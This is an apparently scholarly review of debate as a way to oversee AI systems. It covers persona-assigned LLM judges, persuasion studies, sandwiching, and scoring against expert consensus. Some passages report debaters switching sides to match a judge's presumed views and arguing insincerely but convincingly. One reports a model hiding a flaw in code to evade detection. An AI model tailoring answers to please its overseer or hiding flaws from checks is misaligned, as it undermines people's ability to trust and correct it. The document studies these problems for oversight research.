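After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it had been given. Biased assimilation would predict this polarization, but people in the same study did not show it. Either change alone could be chance (p = .50 for the true belief and .13 for the false one). But on a related subject after the debate, Claude's accuracy with the false belief was 5.6%, compared with 14.7% on the debated subject beforehand. With the true belief, it was 96.5%, compared with 88.9%. Both differences had p-values of about .03 before correction for multiple tests. Anyone who had used Claude to forecast the human experiment would have expected debate to make people with false beliefs less accurate, when in fact it helped them most.

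Hearing a single adviser had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was given the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was given the false one, as expected if it deferred to the adviser.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more like people, because debate made them more accurate whichever belief they were given. Averaged over both beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = .022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001). But no model given a false belief improved as much as people did.

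Models also stuck more closely to their general beliefs than people did. Before any debate, the commercial models' specific answers matched their assigned belief 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own beliefs 67% of the time. In the chats where one person joined two models, model judges with the true belief were 62 to 66 points more accurate than those with the false one. Among people, the gap was 27 to 32 points. A model following an instruction is more consistent than people, who may hold beliefs that don't fit together, forget what they said a minute ago, or happen to know an isolated fact about a specific topic such as the Concorde.

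People became more confident after debates, while every commercial model with an assigned belief became less confident, even when its answers had improved.

The small open models were mostly less accurate after debates. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. Qwen's accuracy also fell significantly under every method that stated the belief in the prompt. When the one-sentence instruction gave Qwen a false belief, its accuracy dropped from 44.7% to 13.5%.

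Much of the loss of accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed each debate twice, once with the true side first and once with it second. When Gemma was assigned a true belief, it was right 94.8% of the time with the true side first and 29.3% with it second. Without an assigned belief, the gap was about 40 points for both Gemma and Llama. People in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues also did better when the truthful side spoke first, but by a smaller margin of 22 points. We can learn little about how beliefs and arguments interact from a judge that mostly picks the first argument, and averaging the two orders hides this problem.

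### Why the two studies disagree

Giving GPT-4o human beliefs raised its final accuracy as a debate judge from 69.8% to at least 77.3% in the COVID-19 study, but lowered it from 84.8% to 60.9% in the other study. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't easily explain why their results differ.

The instructions are probably part of the reason. Carro and colleagues told judges to rely only on their assigned belief and the debate, and to ignore their general knowledge. The COVID-19 prompt had no such rule, so GPT-4o could play a skeptic and still use its knowledge of viruses. Carro and colleagues also told judges to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that this may be hard for a model to reconcile with responding authentically from its assigned perspective, and that some of their results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

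The beliefs also influenced the answers to different degrees. In the science study, the general belief strongly favored one of the two specific answers. Half of the judges had a belief that favored the wrong answer, which kept the judges' average accuracy near 50% before the debate. By contrast, none of the 13 survey answers bears on one of the COVID-19 claims, that ferrets pass the virus to one another in a different way than humans do, so a skeptical persona would do little harm there.

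The debates in the science study also gave the models little new information. As Carro and colleagues point out, the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training and went wrong only because of the belief they had been told to hold. The researchers say their models without assigned beliefs beat people, in line with the COVID-19 study, but in the COVID-19 study GPT-4o without a persona only matched people (69.8% against 70.1%).

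Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether debate helped the judges. In the science study, all five commercial models without assigned beliefs finished above 78%, compared with 57.6% for people, but measurements taken before the debate show that most of this accuracy came from knowledge the models already had. Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly from the arguments. The persona judges' 78.5% on COVID-19 may also come mostly from prior knowledge, which would be easy to check by asking them for an answer before the debate.

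### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists had to distinguish a model's accuracy from its resemblance to people before debate researchers did. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real survey respondents and found that its answers reproduced many patterns in how different groups of Americans vote and think. But in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups and found large mismatches, which remained when they told a model which group to represent.

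Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, that ChatGPT could match the average answers in a national survey but varied much less than real people do. Its answers also shifted with small changes in wording, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. In a debate experiment, simulated skeptics might likewise be right as often as real ones but all fall for the same argument.

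Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models told to speak as members of a demographic group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group, and portrayed its members as too similar. A simulated vaccine skeptic may therefore be closer to a mainstream person's idea of a skeptic than to a real one. Real skeptics include people who had a bad reaction to a vaccine and people who distrust drug companies, and a rebuttal that persuades one group may not persuade the other.

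A stand-in judge has to match both people's opinions and the way they respond to arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models without personas and found that the models did not reproduce human motivated reasoning. The information the models read sometimes also affected whether they gave an opinion at all. Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by forbidding their judges to refuse, but a forced answer may not be one the model would otherwise have given.

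Giving a model a persona can introduce the missing bias. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) found that models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence about gun control correctly when the correct reading suited that persona. Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed, much like Taber and Lodge's instructions to students to be fair. A bias can also be in the right direction but the wrong size, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4. Before trusting simulated judges on a new debate format, researchers would need to test how often they reach the same verdicts and make the same mistakes as people who judged some of the same debates.

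### Debaters who know what the judge believes

In one version of the COVID-19 experiment, the debaters also received the judge's persona, including all 13 answers, and were told to use it to their advantage. Accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about the judge. Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges with personas work particularly well when debaters adapt to them, but the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

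There is no sign that tailoring arguments to the judge's persona helped the wrong side overall. But both debaters knew the persona, so tailoring could have helped the false side with skeptical judges and the true side with mainstream ones, and the two effects could have canceled out in the average. To check, researchers would need to report separately the debates in which the right answer conflicts with the persona's beliefs. They would also need to test real people, because a model playing a skeptic does not have a real skeptic's resentment of health agencies and may not respond to appeals to it.

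The debaters in the pangolin debate had this information about their skeptical judge. The winner discussed only genetics and never mentioned the judge's beliefs, so debaters told to exploit a persona don't always make an obvious attempt to do it.

In a 2025 study of moral and other subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that debaters take the judge into account when they can choose a side. The models seldom dropped their own positions when the researchers left out the description of the judge, so the judge's presumed views probably caused them to switch sides when it was included. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as single advisers, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they faced an opponent.

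This behavior matters most for open consultancy, because an adviser who knows that someone distrusts masks might pick the answer that person wants to hear, and the adviser's reliability would then depend on who was asking. The 2025 study doesn't show that models would do this on factual questions, because its questions had no agreed answers and models could switch sides without saying anything false.

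The models were less persuasive when they argued against their own positions, but another model, GPT-5-chat, rated these insincere arguments as clearer and more relevant than the sincere ones. The insincere arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Clear, well-documented arguments are therefore not a sign that a debater is arguing for its own position.

The judge in that study, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, it still favored the same side 78% to 86% of the time. Some of those questions may have had a stronger side, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's own prior beliefs played a substantial part, so leaving out the persona doesn't remove the judge's opinions.

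Experiments with people have produced mixed results on how much tailoring arguments to the listener helps a persuader. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024), participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had facts such as their age, education and politics, their odds of moving toward its position were about 82% higher than their odds of moving toward a human opponent's. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people. In these, tailoring had little effect, far less than training a model to persuade or telling it to pack its messages with information.

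The larger study is better evidence about the typical effect of tailoring, and it suggests that debaters may gain little from knowing a judge's demographic details. Knowing the judge's specific beliefs could be more useful. A truthful debater who knows that the judge distrusts official death records can cite evidence from insurers or funeral homes instead, but the opponent can use the same knowledge to reinforce that distrust. Neither study tested which debater would gain more.

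## Scoring against experts when the aim is to go beyond them

Somebody has to decide which of the judges' verdicts are right, whether the judges are people or language models. On contested claims, researchers usually let experts decide, which is awkward for a method meant to supervise AI systems that know more than experts do. Carro and colleagues begin by asking how anyone can oversee AI that surpasses human intelligence, then score judges on pairs of statements that the researchers wrote themselves. Rahman and colleagues have the same long-term aim and score judges against labels based on journal articles.

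The problem can be put as an argument:

1. Debate is for questions on which AI systems know more than experts.
2. Experiments on contested claims score judges by what experts believe.
3. A judge whom a debate leads to a truth that experts reject therefore loses points.
4. A procedure that only brings judges back to the consensus can get a perfect score.

The opening premise is too broad, because debate can also be used to help people reach the answer an expert would give. That would greatly benefit someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, and expert opinion is a sensible standard for scoring debate used this way. The argument matters only when researchers treat the same results as evidence that debate could supervise a system more capable than any expert.

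The premise about scoring holds for contested claims but not for all debate research. The hidden stories in earlier experiments, and the programming and logic problems that Elasky and colleagues used, have answers that don't depend on expert opinion.

When judges are scored against expert answers, the penalty for outdoing the experts depends on how often the experts are wrong. Suppose they are wrong on 5 of 100 claims. A judge who always repeats the experts is right on 95 claims but scores 100. A judge who spots all five expert mistakes and makes three mistakes on the other claims is right on 97 but scores 92. Current judges are right only about 60% or 70% of the time, so five wrong expert answers will seldom change which procedure scores higher. The distortion grows as judges approach the experts' level, and debate would have to work at that level to take judges beyond the experts.

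A judge can also easily score well without supervising anything. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever answer an AI picks. Given the choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be very accurate until the AI lied. On a claim about vaccines, a judge could do equally well by working out which side the health agencies support.

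### Sandwiching

The standard reply is that researchers can practice with judges who know less than today's experts. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could. The experts take no part until the end, when they check the result.

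*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives more detailed rules. The non-experts can use the model however they like but can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. If they fail, the researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with good reason to be confident, when no expert is available to check.

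Their own experiment was a simplified version without debate. Participants answered 100 exam questions on specialized subjects with a chatbot's help. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people working alone and 66% for the model at its best. Combining four people's answers raised the figure to 78%, still short of the estimated 90% for experts. On the 84 questions where the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The participants had become more accurate, but they couldn't tell when to trust the result. They were also shown the right answer after each question, an advantage that supervisors of a superhuman system would lack.

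### What the extrapolation assumes

Sandwiching is evidence about superhuman AI only if a method that works below the experts' level keeps working above it. Cotra argues that a method has a good chance of doing so if it has already worked in several fields and for people of different abilities, and if nobody has built the experts' knowledge into the tools. There would then be no particular reason for it to fail just as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

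That is reasonable for a small step, but the risk of failure rises with the distance. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled a chain in which each trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one. They measured the gap between the first supervisor and the final system in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap, supervision by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time in their model, and the rate fell as the gap grew. They used questions with answer keys to estimate how debate judges improve with ability, so even this forecast assumes that the trend holds for questions without them.

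When claims are contested, judges' agreement with experts is even weaker evidence that debate would help them go beyond experts. Almost everyone knows what health agencies think of vaccines, whereas a participant stuck on an exam question usually doesn't know which option experts prefer. Debate could therefore make judges more accurate on contested claims by teaching them to recognize the consensus and defer to it, which doesn't help when there is no consensus or when it is wrong.

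The COVID-19 experiment gave judges many chances to do this. The web pages that debaters could cite probably included reports of the research behind the labels. The strict rules of sandwiching would exclude such expert writing. Removing it would be hard, since most of a language model's information about viruses comes from experts' writing.

Sandwiching also assumes that the experts know more and act in good faith. Few people doubt either about the bilingual speakers who check a translation. But many vaccine skeptics accept that public health officials know more than they do and still think the officials are lying.

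Researchers could test whether judges are just recognizing the consensus by asking them, before and after a debate, what most scientists think of the claim. If the only judges who improved were those who changed their answers to that question, the debate probably taught them what scientists believe. Researchers could also use unpublished laboratory results, so that debaters have no consensus on those results to cite.

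Cotra suggests another check for models that are better than every expert: give experts and ordinary people the same AI assistance and see whether they train similar models. For contested claims, researchers could check whether mainstream and skeptical judges reach the same verdicts after a debate. They did not in the experiment on little-known science, where a 26-point gap in accuracy remained. Researchers can measure agreement without an answer key, though it would not prove that both groups were right.

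### A debate that is supposed to end in consensus

*Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024) describes Climinator, a system that checks claims about the climate. Its goal is agreement with experts. Several language models act as advocates, each drawing on a different collection of texts, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Another model, the mediator, combines their verdicts and asks follow-up questions if they disagree.

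On 170 claims from the fact-checking site Climate Feedback, the advocates never disagreed enough for a debate to start, because all their sources rested on mainstream climate science. The researchers therefore added an advocate that drew on reports from the NIPCC, a group that denies the scientific consensus. In a version where this advocate faced only the IPCC advocate, the system's verdicts matched those of Climate Feedback's reviewers on 58.2% of claims after one round and 95.3% after two. Leippold and colleagues present this return to the consensus as evidence that the system is robust.

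The improvement is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers counted as wrong the 64 claims that the mediator had left open for follow-up questions after the first round. Of the roughly 104 claims it had decided, the mediator matched the reviewers on 99, or about 95%. So the second round mostly settled open claims and corrected few verdicts. Climate Feedback also mostly reviews errors, so a program that called all 170 claims incorrect would have matched the reviewers on 156 of them, or 91.8%.

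The result is encouraging for automatic fact-checking, since the IPCC is a far better guide to the climate than the NIPCC. But it can't show whether the mediator weighed the evidence or recognized the more respected source. The researchers told the mediator to ignore its own knowledge and only mediate, but a model may not be able to do that. A better test would hide where each argument came from, or give the advocates only evidence from before a scientific question was settled and score the mediator by what researchers found later.

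A few of Climinator's recorded errors are debatable. It rated the claim that the Amazon is near a tipping point from rainforest to savannah as "mostly accurate", while Climate Feedback called it "imprecise", which the researchers counted as incorrect. Yet the study's lead author had told Climate Feedback that the claim did not in itself misrepresent the work. The mediator also rated as mostly accurate the claim that the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 prediction was wrong, because Hansen had predicted too much warming, but added that the claim lacked context. The answer key listed it as "incorrect". GPT-4 had produced the key for that set of claims from a website's explanations, so Climinator was marked wrong for disagreeing with GPT-4's reading of the experts.

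### Claims that time will settle

An answer key can go beyond experts if it consists of facts that nobody knew when the judges answered. Cotra gives the example of picking stocks, where a year of prices shows who was right. Forecasting tournaments supply many such questions. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from one tournament, all published after the models' training data ended. Groups of three models made forecasts, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, the exchange reduced their error score by about 4%. Three copies of one model did not improve. No model had to argue for a side and there was no separate judge, so this was not a test of debate, but the same questions would suit one.

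A contested claim can sometimes become a forecast. Researchers could ask judges whether a trial now under way will find fewer infections among people who wear masks, rather than whether masks work. Mainstream and skeptical judges should give different answers, and neither group can look up the result. The trial might be misleading, though, and a single result can't show whether a 70% forecast was sensible, so the method needs many questions. Someone also has to decide what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a tradeoff in prediction markets between fast but brittle automation and accurate but costly human arbitration.

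Replications offer answers of a similar kind. The Center for Open Science ran a competition in which automated systems predicted whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that no team in the first round got a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. All 15 teams beat that baseline in the second round, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which covered 41 findings about health behavior. In the second round, 78% of the findings that the systems rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those rated least likely.

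Only 46% to 55% of the findings replicated in each round. These were social and behavioral studies, so the rate may be different for virology, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Still, these rates are a reason not to treat one published article as the right answer. In a debate version, one side could argue that a finding will replicate and the other that it won't. Judges who trusted all published research would do badly. But replication tests whether a result recurs, and two studies with the same flaw can get the same wrong answer.

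### Experts who changed their minds

Sometimes most experts are wrong. In the early 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all their ulcer patients, and by the mid-1990s antibiotics had become the standard treatment.

Suppose researchers stage a debate on whether a bacterium causes most ulcers and allow only evidence published by the end of 1985. One side can cite patients' biopsies and the stomach inflammation Marshall developed after drinking a culture of the bacteria. The other can reply that Marshall never got an ulcer, that many people without ulcers carry the bacteria, and that acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers.

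A fair judge might end the debate giving the theory a 40% chance. That verdict would be marked correct under a 1985 answer key, because it leans toward "false", and wrong under a modern one. Neither mark shows that the judge came much closer to the truth than the experts did. Brier scores, where lower is better, capture this difference. If a typical expert gave the theory a 5% chance, the expert scores 0.90 and the judge scores 0.36.

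The airborne spread of COVID-19 is closer to the beliefs in debate experiments. In March 2020, the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that it was. Rahman and colleagues count as true the claim that talking produces droplets which float for eight to 14 minutes, which would have cast doubt on the official position that spring. People who trusted health agencies were likely to be misled. Reversals like this would let researchers test whether debate also corrects judges with mainstream beliefs, which an answer key based on current consensus seldom allows. Rahman and colleagues' filter removes many such cases.

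A test containing only successful challenges to the consensus would reward judges for always siding with the challenger. The test should also include failed challenges, such as the 1989 announcement of cold fusion, and these should outnumber the successes because most challenges fail. On this test, a good procedure would lead judges to give higher probabilities to the theories that turned out to be right.

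A harder problem is that the outcomes of these cases are now widely known. Any current language model has been trained on text saying that bacteria cause ulcers, and this may still influence its arguments when it is told to debate as if it were 1985. Disguising the disease might hide the answer from people, but probably not from a capable model. Using models trained only on older text would be a cleaner solution, but they would have to be good enough to hold a debate. Using little-known reversals of expert opinion would also help with human judges.

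### Planted errors and the reward for honesty

Researchers can be sure that an error exists if they plant it. Engels and colleagues had one model hide a flaw in a computer program, so that the program passed its usual tests but failed on one chosen input, and had a second model try to detect it. More capable models were better at producing a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect. The researchers note that many of the flaws were obvious to people, unlike the ones real attackers use.

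Researchers could do the same in a debate about masks by changing a figure in a study or inventing a quotation, then checking whether the opponent exposes the error and the judge responds. Half the errors should favor skeptics and half the mainstream view. This could work even for the origin of COVID-19, because researchers would know which debater had used false evidence without knowing where the virus came from. The results would show how well debate catches the kinds of error researchers think to plant, but would reveal little about mistakes the whole field shares.

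Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different score, which measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with 0.6, the difference in natural logs is about 0.29, while for the judge who believes everything it is zero.

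The COVID-19 results allow a rough calculation, using the share of judges who sided with the AI in place of the judges' probabilities:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Mainstream judges | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Skeptical judges | 0.43 | 0.80 |

By this measure, debate rewards honesty much more than consultancy does, among both groups of judges. The score also doesn't depend on how often the adviser is right. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would make judges more accurate than debate did, but would still lose little by lying. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing an assistant today, while the agent score difference is better for choosing how to train one.

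Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found that debate rewarded truth more than any other procedure they tried. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. But researchers have to know which answer is true to calculate the score. On a contested claim, they would be measuring how much a procedure rewards agreement with the answer key, which may be wrong.

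Experts may help even when they can't give the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists to rule out wrong options, as a cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will match the excluded option a third of the time, so if a model's answers match it on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%. This doesn't help with true-or-false claims, because an expert who can rule out one answer already knows the other is correct.

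### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, a person can accept a result that no expert could have found. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. If an AI system proves a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove, the program can confirm the proof without relying on anyone's opinion about whether the theorem is true.

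People still have to make sure that the software has checked the right statement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express. Debate could help, since one AI could look for mismatches and a mathematician could judge a short, specific objection.

The same paper works out when a person can safely accept a claim from an AI they don't trust. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known chance of exposing an error. For example, if a conference timetable has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random will reveal a violation at least 2% of the time, however clever the AI is. Repeating the check makes it increasingly unlikely that a violation goes unnoticed.

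In a dispute about vaccines, nobody has a complete list of what must be true for the conclusion to hold. It might depend on how a trial chose its volunteers, how doctors recorded deaths, or something that nobody has thought of. A judge can check 50 points, find no errors and still not know how likely the claim is to be false. Debaters could use software to confirm a calculation or find a quotation in its source, but software can't determine whether the volunteers in a trial were similar enough to the people who will get the vaccine.
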